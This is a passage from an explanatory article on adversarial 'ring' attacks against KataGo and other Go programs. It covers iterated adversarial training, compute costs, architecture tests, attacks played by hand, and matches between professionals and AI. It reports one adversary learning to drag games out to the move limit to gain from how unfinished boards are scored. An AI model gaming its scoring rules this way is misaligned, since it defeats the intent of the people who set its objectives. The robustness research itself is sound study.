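KataGo's developer wants to keep the program strong in ordinary games, so he adds adversarial positions sparingly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also tries a heavier treatment, *iterated adversarial training*, in which the defender and the attacker take turns to improve:

1. The victim trains against the latest adversary until its win rate stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
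2. The adversary then trains against the improved victim.
3. The victim's next round of training begins from the network it has just produced.

The first victim was the 2022 network, and the first adversary was the original cyclic one. The victim learned only from its own moves in games against the adversary, so each of these games yielded half as much data as a self-play game. Adversarial games made up about 10% of the victim's training data, far more than in KataGo's own run. In preliminary experiments, raising that share to 20% or more often made the network much weaker at ordinary Go, while lowering it to 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

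The victim used 300 visits in these games and soon won more than 95% of them in every round. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days. The researchers kept training it in the hope of reaching 100%, but it rarely did. Even after millions of training steps against an opponent that plays terrible Go, this strong program still occasionally lost to it. The victim lost far more often with less search: with 8 visits in the ninth round, it won only 49% of games at first and 74% by the end.

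Each new adversary found another kind of ring:

| Round | Victim's training (V100 GPU-days) | Adversary's training (V100 GPU-days) | What the adversary built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | A small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | A very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | A smaller ring, less regular in shape |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | A small inner group that the victim cuts off from the adversary's territory |
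| 5 | 12 | 862 | Much the same as in round 4, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | Much the same as in round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | An inner group with kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | An inner group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | A small, diamond-shaped inner group |

The victims did not learn a general defence against these attacks, although to a human player they are all the same trick and one defence works against them all. Each victim could beat every earlier adversary, but the next adversary usually beat it, at least when the victim used little search. The last adversary won 59% of its games against the last victim when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against a victim using more than 512. It could also beat all the earlier victims, so the weakness it exploited had survived every round.

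Later victims may have kept their defences against earlier adversaries because their training data always included the games from all previous rounds. The researchers had not planned this, and it means we cannot tell whether the victims would still have defended against the old rings without those games.

The last adversary was also unusual because it was developed from the ones that the victim had trained against. To imitate an outside attacker, the researchers trained two more adversaries without using any of the intermediate adversaries. The first started from the early checkpoint that had not yet learned to use rings. It won 81% of its games against the last victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

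This adversary also learned to attack rings, which suggests that they were still the easiest weakness to find. The victim's rings now contain *bamboo joints*, each made of two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. An opponent normally can't separate the pairs, because if she plays at one point in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and then threatens to split a joint. The victim routinely connects the joint, which leaves its ring with only one liberty, when it could have saved the ring by capturing some of the exposed stones.

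The second outside adversary started from the original cyclic one and won 91% of games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. It passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, this works only because one of KataGo's settings stops the victim, playing White, from passing in reply and winning immediately. The researchers think that the adversary would have found another ring attack without that setting.

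The iterated training helped against new attackers at high visits. Neither outside adversary came close to the original adversary's 97% win rate against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training, but the original had also stalled for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deep search. They might have done the same with more training. The last adversary in the series still won at 65,536 visits, so successful attacks exist at that level.

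### The price of defence

Over the nine rounds, training the victim to defend itself took 282 GPU-days, and training the adversaries to find the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but the ratio does not favour the defender, because she cannot train against an attack until someone has found it. Here she has to supply the compute for both, while an attacker needs to find only one attack that works.

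One way to measure how well a victim resists is *training-compute robustness*, the least computation that would be enough to train an adversary to beat it reliably. If $C(a)$ is the computation needed to train adversary $a$, then for a victim $v$

$$R_p(v)=\min\{\,C(a) : a \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of its games against } v\,\}$$

An adversary counts only if it uses no more computation per move than the victim. Any successful adversary gives an upper limit for $R_p(v)$, but there may be another that takes less computation to train. With $p=0.5$, the limit is at most the computation used to train the victim, since a copy of the victim would win half the games.

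Based on the original adversary, beating the 2022 network required at most 10% of the compute used to train it. The May 2024 network took 41,511 GPU-days to train, and the big adversary took 3,671, or 9%, including all the training it inherited from earlier adversaries. By this measure, almost a year and a half of training on ring positions had not increased the share of KataGo's training compute needed to beat it. Someone who already had the earlier adversary needed less than 1% of the victim's training compute.

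*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a ratio of 26% for the last victim of the nine rounds. Both sides of that ratio include the compute spent on the original adversary and on those from the first eight rounds, so the figure is less clear an improvement than it looks. The last adversary's own round took 1,005 GPU-days.

The compute needed to train an attack also depends on luck and on details of the training. While training against the December 2023 network, the gift adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights until they reached the move limit. The program then scored the unfinished board, which could favour the adversary even if it would have lost by playing on. At one point, 59% of its games ended this way. The adversary stopped doing this only after the researchers counted these games as losses, and later as worse than ordinary losses.

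The last victim lost some ordinary strength as it gained its defences. At 4,096 visits each, it loses 66% of games to the 2022 network, and its estimated rating is 107 points lower. It is still far stronger than any human. The adversarial games may not be responsible for the whole loss, because the researchers also simplified the self-play part of its training, using a single set of rules and leaving out handicap games and the mix of deep and quick searches. KataGo's own networks kept getting stronger while they trained on ring positions, but there were so few of these positions that any loss of strength would be hard to detect.

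### Separate shapes, or too little training?

The results look like those of a network that learns shapes one at a time. After eight rounds of retraining on different rings, the victim lost to a ninth that a person would find no harder than the rest. *Beyond the Board* concludes that the robustness the victim gained does not transfer to adversaries it has not seen.

That is too sweeping, because in the paper's own cross-tests, what the victims learned from other adversaries' rings also worked against the continuous adversary's rings. That adversary had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network and took no part in the nine rounds. The victims still got steadily better at beating it over the first four rounds, and it won only 5% of its games against the last victim. Transfer in the other direction was much worse. The last adversary of the nine rounds had not trained against the December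 2023 network, but it won 66% of its games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

The defence works against some unfamiliar rings but not others. This could be because the network has memorized patterns that also cover positions similar to its training examples, or because it has only partly learned a general procedure.

A rough count of the examples makes it less likely that the training was too small to teach a general procedure. Between December 2022 and December 2023, KataGo's training run produced about 870 million new examples. If ring positions made up between 0.08% and 0.4% of them, the network trained on between 0.7 and 3.5 million. The nine rounds used roughly 64 million new examples, of which about 6 million came from games against adversaries. Either number would be ample if the network could learn the procedure from a modest sample.

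The variety of possible positions is a bigger concern. Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* lists about ten ways in which fights around a ring can differ, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and how big that is, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved. Even with only two possibilities each, ten features would give about a thousand combinations, though some could not occur. The nine adversaries in the series covered only a few of these, and each started from the one before it. Once an adversary has found a weakness that works, training also gives it no extra reward for finding a second.

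But ordinary races to capture vary in nearly all the same ways as rings, and KataGo handles most of them well. According to Wu, what it learned from those races does not carry over well enough to rings. If the network judged every race by one procedure, and that procedure failed on rings only because it counted some liberties twice, then correcting the count should have fixed its judgment of most rings at once. Nine rounds of training did not produce such a correction.

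This counts against the simplest form of the double-counting explanation, but not against double counting as the original source of the error. Training may have added exceptions on top of a faulty count instead of repairing it. This is quite plausible given the iterated training, which started from a network that had already taken over 21,000 GPU-days to train, added 282 more, and changed its parameters at a tenth of KataGo's usual rate. So light an adjustment may be more likely to add exceptions than to rebuild how the network counts. The comparison of KataGo's checkpoints showed that retraining changed the channels that respond to closed rings, but that would happen whether training repaired the count or added exceptions to it.

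KataGo also has trouble with rare positions that contain no ring. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses a famous problem from an eighteenth-century collection. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses the fight elsewhere. Wu says a program trained only on normal games is hopeless at this problem. After a week of training on games that all began from that position, KataGo found promising new moves. This fits the idea that the network is reliable mainly where it has had a lot of practice.

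To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need a test that no adversary has shaped. They could generate thousands of ring positions that vary systematically in Wu's features, train the network on some combinations of those features, and measure its errors on the others. If the network were learning a general procedure, errors on the untrained combinations should fall along with errors on the trained ones, whereas if it were storing shapes, they should fall only for combinations close to those in the training set. Training on more combinations would then show whether the earlier experiments lacked enough variety.

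*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* leaves open the possibility that training on a large enough collection of attacks would make a Go program robust. Finding attacks takes most of the computation, so the paper recommends looking for methods that need less. It also suggests a defence that keeps updating the victim while an adversary tries to learn its weaknesses. The paper's adversaries all trained against a frozen victim, so they had as long as they needed to find an attack that worked every time.

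### KataGo's defences since mid-2024

The May 2024 network is the latest with a published result against a newly trained adversary. It was not KataGo's strongest at the time, because the project had just begun releasing larger, 28-block networks. The researchers left these out because they would have had to adapt their attack software to a new version of KataGo. There appears to be no published test of the 28-block networks or anything newer.

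In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, which he attributes to the examples added by hand. He still regards the underlying problem as unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and the right surroundings will defeat the network. His first claim is compatible with the high win rates of new adversaries, because it concerns positions that people already know about, and many of these, or similar ones, were presumably in the training data.

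KataGo's release notes from July 2024 to May 2026 do not mention rings. The omission means little because the notes describe the software, and the ring positions are part of the separate training run. A few of the changes are relevant to weaknesses that the attacks exposed. For example, since April 2025 the search, given enough visits, has by default properly considered both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game. This should help against premature passes.

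An experimental KataGo feature from October 2025 deals with blind spots during analysis. When a user steps forward through a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program stores the corrected evaluation. If the user then steps back, the search is much more likely to find the move from the earlier position. This could help someone studying a ring that KataGo has misjudged, but only if they already suspect a mistake. The feature is off by default and does not change the network.

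KataGo's networks have since changed more fundamentally. Its May 2026 notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers, a design in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. By that summer, KataGo had released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, a commercial service that analyses players' games, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often, but it mentions no test on rings. In September 2026, KataGo reported that its main training run was using the new models and progressing well.

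## Other architectures and other Go programs

Every victim so far has been a KataGo network with convolutional layers. The weakness to rings could come from something David Wu built into KataGo, from convolution, or from training by self-play. Testing other programs can help separate these causes.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues ran the original cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other open-source programs at superhuman settings. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero and lack KataGo's additions, such as the ownership and score targets, so those additions cannot explain their losses.

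An obvious objection is that these win rates are low, since both programs won well over 90% of the games. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied by working out how good a human would have to be to do as well. The top-ranked player's rating was then 3,828, so someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would have a rating of

$$3828-400\log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035}\approx 3252$$

and would be among the best 250 players in the world. But the adversary loses to Wang himself, who is a weak amateur. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win about one game in 100,000, so the adversary's ordinary skill cannot explain even a few wins in a hundred. In the games it won, it captured a ring, as it does against KataGo.

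The low rates also do not show that Leela Zero and ELF judge rings much better than KataGo. To win, the adversary has to get its opponent to build a ring and then leave that ring in danger, and it had learned to do this only against KataGo. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict Leela Zero's and ELF's replies, because modelling those programs properly would have taken a lot of extra programming. Wang was not sure that a better model would have helped.

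Showing a program ready-made positions tests its judgement without this complication. A Go player's video tests two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, this way, and both misjudge rings much as KataGo does. Such a test does not show that an opponent could create these positions in a game, although a human expert has done so against Leela Zero.

In Go Magic's interview, Wu says that pretty much every program people were able to test has the weakness, so it is not unique to KataGo. But all these programs probably combine convolutional networks with self-play (Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, so their designs are uncertain), and testing more programs like them could not show which of the two causes the weakness.

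### A transformer trained from scratch

To separate them, researchers needed a program that learned by self-play without convolution. They had first tried convolutions that each covered a wider area of the board, which did not help. But those networks trained on KataGo's old self-play games, so they could have learned its misjudgements.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a cleaner experiment, with a *vision transformer* trained only on games against itself. This design, first developed for images, replaces convolution with *attention*. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points and uses the same weights everywhere on the board. In an attention layer, each point can draw information directly from any other point, and the network computes the weight for each one from the current board position.

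KataGo's pooling also carries information across the whole board, but an average cannot identify which distant stones belong to the same chain as a given stone. Attention could in principle identify them.

The transformer had 16 layers, and its training took 563 V100 GPU-days. The rest of the recipe was similar to KataGo's. The researchers estimated its strength in three ways, described on the project's page *Vision transformer*:

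- Games against KataGo networks gave it a rating of 3,877 at 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals.
- On the public server KGS, it ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo programs.
- With 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points, lost to Ryan Li, and won the rematch with Li by 4 points.

Three games are weak evidence on their own, but the other results also indicate that the program is very strong. But it relies heavily on search. KataGo's December 2023 network becomes superhuman at 64 visits, while the transformer needed about 500 times as many to get near the top human level.

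The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against one using 512 visits. This is six fewer doublings of search than the setting at which the transformer is rated 3,877. If each doubling adds 148 points, as estimated for an earlier KataGo network, its rating at 512 visits would be about 2,990. That is still professional strength, and an opponent that loses to amateurs should almost never beat it.

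The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days. It then won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The new adversary tends to build small groups inside the ring and fill most of the board with stones.

In one game that the adversary won, the transformer closed a ring at move 248 and captured the group inside it at move 255. Capturing the inner group is the standard human defence. The adversary then built a new group in the emptied space, and by move 283 the ring could no longer be saved. The transformer could evidently find the capture but did not detect that its ring was still in danger afterwards.

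The transformer also misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where the 18-stone ring in the earlier diagram would fit with its attackers around it. The error therefore does not require a chain that stretches across a full-size board. Attention also connects every point on the board to every other in one step.

### What the transformer rules out

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but its experiment shows only that convolution is not a necessary cause, because a network without it has the same weakness. Convolution could still make the problem worse in the networks that use it. Testing this would require training a convolutional network for the same 563 GPU-days and attacking it for the same 409, which the researchers did not do.

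The transformer was also small and trained for only 563 GPU-days, 2.6% of the 21,681 used for KataGo's 2022 network. Longer training might have corrected the error, although the 2022 network's much longer run did not. The paper leaves open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

The result does not refute every version of Wu's idea that the network evaluates groups by a local procedure that fails on rings, either. A transformer could also count liberties by adding up totals along a chain, and could do it faster. If each layer adds to a stone's total the one from the far end of the stretch already covered, that stretch doubles with every layer, so six layers are enough for a chain of 64 stones. On a ring, the stretches would overlap and the network would count liberties twice, just as it would when counting stone by stone. Attention would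 make this mistake easier to avoid, for instance by tracking where each liberty is, but training rewards that only if rings matter in the training games.

In its first game against Li, the transformer fell behind in the Flying Dagger, the corner opening that KataGo misplayed until its developers added positions from it to the training. The transformer was trained without those positions. So a second known weakness, unrelated to rings, apparently appeared in a network with a different architecture. One game is weak evidence, but this is what we would expect if both weaknesses come from positions that self-play rarely explores.

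### Mixing convolution with attention

A network that uses both methods gave a more encouraging result. *ResTNet* (2024) presented the network as a defence against adversarial policies. Ju and colleagues published a later version of the paper in 2025, with the same defence figures, under a title about combining local and global knowledge.

The comparison used two networks of ten blocks each. One is the entirely convolutional network whose errors on rings were described earlier. The other has three transformer blocks spaced among seven convolutional ones. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players.

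| Test | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting who owns the ring | 2.58 ± 0.59 | 1.07 ± 0.37 |
| Games lost to the original cyclic adversary | 70.44% ± 3.34% | 23.91% ± 3.13% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% ± 0.24% | 80.01% ± 0.19% |

The mixed network probably judges most of these rings correctly and is confidently wrong about the rest. This would explain why its average error, 1.07, is slightly worse than the 1 it would score by predicting 0 everywhere. If a network were always completely confident, each wrong judgement would contribute an error of 4 and each right one an error of 0, so averages of 2.58 and 1.07 would correspond to 65% and 27% of rings misjudged. These shares are close to the shares of games the two networks lost.

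Ju and colleagues started the games from 24 positions taken from the adversary's games against KataGo, each with a ring already on the board. Each network played 30 games from every position. The margins of error in the table are calculated as if each network's 720 games were independent, but games from the same position are likely to end the same way, so the real uncertainty is greater. In the worst case, the test amounts to 24 independent results, and the margins grow to about 18 and 17 percentage points. Even then, the two ranges do not overlap, so the improvement on these positions is probably real.

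The difference may be smaller on other positions. The adversary successfully attacked KataGo in all 24 games, so the games over-represent rings that a convolutional network misjudges. A different kind of network could do better on them simply because it makes its mistakes on other positions.

More importantly, the adversary was not trained against the mixed network. Such training can make a large difference. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary but 78% to the fine-tuned one, even though it searched 128 times as much in the second test. KataGo's retrained networks also defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them. The mixed network's loss rate of 23.91% therefore gives little idea of how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Ju and colleagues suggest designing other adversarial strategies as future work.

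The ladder result suggests that attention helps with more than rings, since the outcome of a ladder can depend on a distant stone. The mixed network's attention in one ring game also suggests this. At one point on the board, one part of the network attends only to the white stones that survive to the end of the game, although they are spread across the whole board. Ju and colleagues picked this example from many possible ones, and high attention does not prove that the network uses the information to judge the ring. Replacing those attention values and measuring the change in predicted ownership would test whether it does.

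### KataGo's move to transformers

In 2024, attention seemed to make Go programs weaker. The vision transformer played worse than KataGo's convolutional networks for the same amount of computation. Ju and colleagues found something similar on 9-by-9 boards, using small networks trained by self-play and two seconds per move. Against a set of KataGo networks, a pure transformer won 39.85% of games, a convolutional network won 54.60%, and the best mixture of the two won 60.80%.

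That changed with KataGo's transformer networks, released in summer 2026. AI Sensei reports that they give stronger analysis from the same number of playouts at about the same speed. KataGo's 2025 release notes mention experiments with *dilated* convolutions, which combine points that are further apart, but not with transformers, and its playing engine still could not run transformers in May 2026.

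These networks would be a far better test of attention than the small transformer from 2024, but there seems to be no published attack on them. KataGo's main training run includes hand-written ring positions, so if its transformers defended well, that could be due to the architecture, those positions, or both. Training a convolutional network on the same data and attacking it equally hard would show how much the architecture contributes.

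### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Since convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation for the weakness, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely remaining candidate. In self-play, a program meets only opponents that are as strong as it is and judge positions the same way. This may discourage exploration and lead training to settle on a way of judging groups that works between two copies but fails badly on groups that form a ring. The paper also suggests that the weakness could lie in deep learning more generally.

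Ju's convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged the rings, which complicates the case against self-play. Strong human players know how to defend a ring, so the results of their games should not teach a network that endangered rings are safe. The network more likely made this error because large rings in danger are rare in human games too. Self-play may then be at fault mainly because it produces too few such positions. The two copies in self-play also share the error, which makes it harder for training to correct.

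Wu cites a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for most groups but not for rings, where an eye that looks false can be real. Such exceptions are very rare in the training games, so a network can fail to learn them whether it uses convolution or attention.

Several other training methods would give a program more varied opponents. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests maintaining a population of strategies instead of a single player. One such method is PSRO, short for *policy-space response oracles*, which works in rounds:

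1. Play the programs in the population against one another and record the average result for each pair.
2. Find the mixture of programs that no single member of the population can beat on average.
3. Train a new program to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add it to the population and start again.

The rock-paper-scissors pattern around KataGo shows why this might help. Suppose that the population consists of KataGo, the original cyclic adversary and an amateur who knows how to defend a ring. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, KataGo averages 1 against the amateur, the amateur averages 1 against the adversary, and the adversary averages 0.94 against KataGo. If $p_K$, $p_A$ and $p_H$ are the shares of KataGo, the adversary and the human amateur, nobody gains against the mixture when

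$$p_H=0.94\,p_A,\qquad p_A=p_K,\qquad 0.94\,p_K=p_H$$

The shares must add up to 100%, so KataGo and the adversary each get 34% and the amateur gets 32%. The next program would therefore face the ring attack in about a third of its training games. At most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's own training games began from ring positions.

However, the method must find the attack before it can train against it. It does this in the third step, which is much like training an adversary against a frozen victim. The original cyclic adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days of such training, and its early wins did not rely on rings. The nine rounds of attack and defence were similar to this method but simpler, and a new ring still beat the last victim. A population could improve on them by keeping several unrelated attackers at once, whereas each adversary in the nine rounds was developed from the one before.

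DeepNash, a program that DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, uses another method, which does not need a population. The method changes the rewards during training so that play settles towards an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, instead of repeatedly adapting to the latest counter-strategy. Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go should not be an obstacle. But the method only approximates an equilibrium, and good results against ordinary opponents would not show how close it comes, since KataGo had such results and was still exploitable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes both methods as future work but does not test them. A fair test would be to train an adversary against the resulting Go program with at least as much computation as the attacks on KataGo used.

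## Human players as attackers and as a standard of comparison

The attacks described so far came from programs that had trained on huge numbers of games against KataGo and could query its network at every move. Human players have neither advantage, so their successful attacks show how precisely an attacker must play to exploit the weakness. Human players also provide a standard for judging KataGo's mistakes, since anyone would make some of them and an amateur would avoid others.

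### A novice against the adversary

According to *Human games*, Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played the original cyclic adversary once with each colour and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also won both his games against the passing adversary.

Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary's search predicted Wang's replies with KataGo's network, so it planned for an opponent who makes KataGo's mistakes. They doubt that a more accurate model of Wang's play would have changed the results, because the adversary already does badly against KataGo checkpoints that it did not train to beat. In ordinary positions the mismatch should matter little, since KataGo's network predicts strong moves and any Go program plans for strong replies. It matters more once there is a ring on the board, because the adversary's plan then depends on its opponent ignoring the danger. An accurate model might stop it from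 wasting moves on such traps, but would not make it able to play ordinary Go.

The researchers also let the public play the adversary for a month on the KGS server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu. This is a novice's rank, since kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and the dan ranks of strong amateurs are above those. Other bots on the server lost to its ring attack, while human novices beat it. These games have the same flaw as Wang's, but they involve many opponents instead of one.

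### Pelrine's games against KataGo and Leela Zero

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. He then played without any help from a computer, following a simple plan:

1. Set up a small group that the program will surround, so that its surrounding stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture unavoidable before the program defends.

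Throughout the game he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won with each handicap |
| KataGo, with a network trained for a tournament | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
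| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

Somebody outside the team ran JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to almost 100% for his win rate. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The wins at 100,000 visits are single published games, so they show that the attack can work at that level but not how often it does.

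Handicap stones are extra stones that one side places on the board before the game starts. A top professional with nine of them would beat any opponent, human or computer, almost every time. Pelrine beat the bot even after giving it nine handicap stones.

The original cyclic adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, but Pelrine won six of nine games against the same program. His wins support the view that the adversary usually failed because it had learned to set its trap only against KataGo. The two win rates are not strictly comparable, because Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary, but Pelrine also beat it when it used 100,000. Other people have since used the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, another open-source program.

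### Why a memorised sequence could not have worked

Pelrine probably did not rely on a memorised sequence of moves, which works only if the opponent gives the expected replies. He faced different networks with different amounts of search, played both colours, and started one game with nine enemy stones on the board. In that game, the bot had a ring of stones around his inner group from the start. By move 141 he had surrounded the ring, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved it by making eyes inside or capturing key stones. The bot did neither, and by move 227 he had captured the ring.

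In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine arranged the stones so that closing the ring was the best move for KataGo, which was playing Black. KataGo closed it and went wrong only later, when it failed to defend. A program that avoided rings would therefore have to give up good moves.

These games imply that the network misjudges a wide range of rings. If the adversary had relied on a delicate arrangement of stones, much as researchers fool image classifiers by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, a person who cannot see the network's outputs could hardly have reproduced its success. We would expect the network to misjudge many rings if it had stored a conclusion about them, and also if it counted their liberties twice.

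### Attacks by hand on later networks

Pelrine repeated the exercise in 2024 with the newer attacks, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports how hard each was to copy:

| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits when he won | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | December 2023 network | 1 (no search) | Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| Continuous cyclic | December 2023 network | 512 | More than 20 attempts |
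| Big cyclic | December 2023 network | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic | Vision transformer | 65,536 | The easiest of the four |

The continuous attack gives the best evidence that Pelrine had understood the strategy. *Positional adversarial training* follows his winning game move by move. In earlier attempts he had built the right shapes, but KataGo detected the danger in time. He then added a step that the trained adversary does not seem to use. His move 277 threatened to cut off a string of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take the string, a valuable capture in itself. It could still have saved the ring at move 280 by capturing part of the group inside, but played elsewhere. Pelrine suspects that a threat with an obvious purpose of its own makes the search less likely to explore an attack on the ring. KataGo makes the same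 critical mistake with 4,096 visits.

The gift attack is difficult for a different reason. KataGo has to search the area enough to give away two stones, but not enough to see what happens a few moves later. The attacker must therefore control how highly KataGo rates moves all over the board. Pelrine easily set up the shapes at 256 and 512 visits, but KataGo did not give up the stones. At 512 visits, then, the gift attack seems to need fine tuning that the ring attack does not, because less search near the ring is always better for the attacker, who can also settle the ring's fate many moves before the capture.

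### Human robustness

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* defines *human robustness* to pick out the mistakes that a person would avoid. The definition uses an imaginary observer who knows everything about a game and can ask a person of ordinary skill to make some of the program's decisions. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer cannot find any moments when that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program.

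The observer chooses the moments because the person cannot be expected to know where the program will fail. If she had to play the whole game, she would need to be better than the program at everything. In Go, a substantially better result can be a win instead of a loss. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes habits that help by accident. For example, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can remove stones an attacker needs later, and the beginners lose this protection once they learn that the captures are unnecessary.

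The definition also needs a limit on the opponents, because no program could pass if we allowed one that plays perfectly against the program but resigns when a human plays instead. For Go, the paper considers opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of compute while querying the victim's network.

All the programs in the paper fail this test even when the standard is an amateur, because an amateur could find the simple defences described earlier. She would capture the group inside the ring in time, avoid giving away two stones, and capture exposed enemy stones instead of connecting a bamboo joint.

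The paper estimates that amateurs would make the right decisions virtually 100% of the time. This is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, though it is easy to believe for moves this simple. Asking amateurs to take over also hints to them that something is wrong. Researchers could avoid giving this hint by mixing the critical positions with quiet ones and asking amateurs for a move in each.

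It also matters when the observer calls on the amateur. In Pelrine's game with the big attack, KataGo's last chance was at move 232, when it could have attacked one of the surrounding groups and forced a seki, which would have given it time to capture another group. A weak amateur might well miss that, but the observer could have called on her earlier, when the defence was simpler.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

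KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match in Seoul in which he received two handicap stones. Shin explained before the match that he had chosen two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", Son reported in the *Korea JoongAng Daily*. He thought three would make him the favourite.

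The two stones were worth about 18 points. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards with 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours for the game (羅, 2026, *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*). Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. KataGo's second move in the first game was one that people rarely play. Shin guessed that the move lost KataGo about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless. He later lost a fight along the lower side and resigned after 245 moves.

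Even the best human can be thrown off by an unfamiliar move, but Shin lost a hard fight to a stronger player and did not overlook something an amateur would see. In the second game, his estimated chance of winning fell sharply from 99% around move 160, but he still won. He won the third by 11.5 points, and The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never dropped below 95%.

Two wins in three games are weak evidence of the exact gap, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least two half the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. According to 경향신문's *[여적]신공지능*, a Korean newspaper column, few professionals withstood it in practice games even with three stones.

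Shin is a stronger player than Pelrine, but he took a two-stone handicap to compete with KataGo, while Pelrine gave his computer opponent nine stones and won. The programs were different, and there seems to be no published test of a ring attack on the version that Shin played. But the comparison shows that results in ordinary play reveal little about whether a program will fall for a trap. The match reports describe Shin winning by building territory, so his games did not test how KataGo judges a ring of stones in danger of capture.

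Shin said afterwards that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. KataGo's search models its opponent as playing as well as KataGo does, so it gives a low value to risky moves that work only if a human makes a mistake. KataGo may therefore win fewer games against people than it could, but this is a different problem from misjudging which stones are safe.

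Shin says in NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？* that he became the world number one by studying KataGo. This is evidence that much of what KataGo has learned is sound knowledge of Go, because patterns that worked only in games between copies of itself would not have helped him beat other people.

### Ke Jie's account of senseless play

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles who lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described pretending to be a fool and playing chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses. He claimed this can work even when the program has nine extra stones. He called it a bug in the program rather than a win by real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about it.

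A user uploaded this account to a Chinese news platform. It is evidence of what Ke said, but without game records or program settings, it doesn't show how often the method works. He also said that researchers had first used a very weak program to beat strong ones and that people then found they could do the same. His description closely matches the published work on KataGo, including the nine stones, so he may have been describing other people's results.

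His explanation is that the program does not know what its opponent is doing. But strange play alone does not beat it, since even 4 visits of search protected the 2022 network against random moves. Pelrine's moves may look senseless to someone who does not know the plan, but they serve a specific purpose, and he needed more than 20 attempts to make one version of the plan work.

### What ratings and casual games miss

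A program can be far stronger than any human and still have a weakness like this because a rating averages over the games that opponents normally play. Suppose a large ring in danger arises in 0.1% of ordinary games, the upper end of David Wu's guess. Suppose also that a program loses all of those games but is otherwise exactly as strong as its opponent. Its win rate is then

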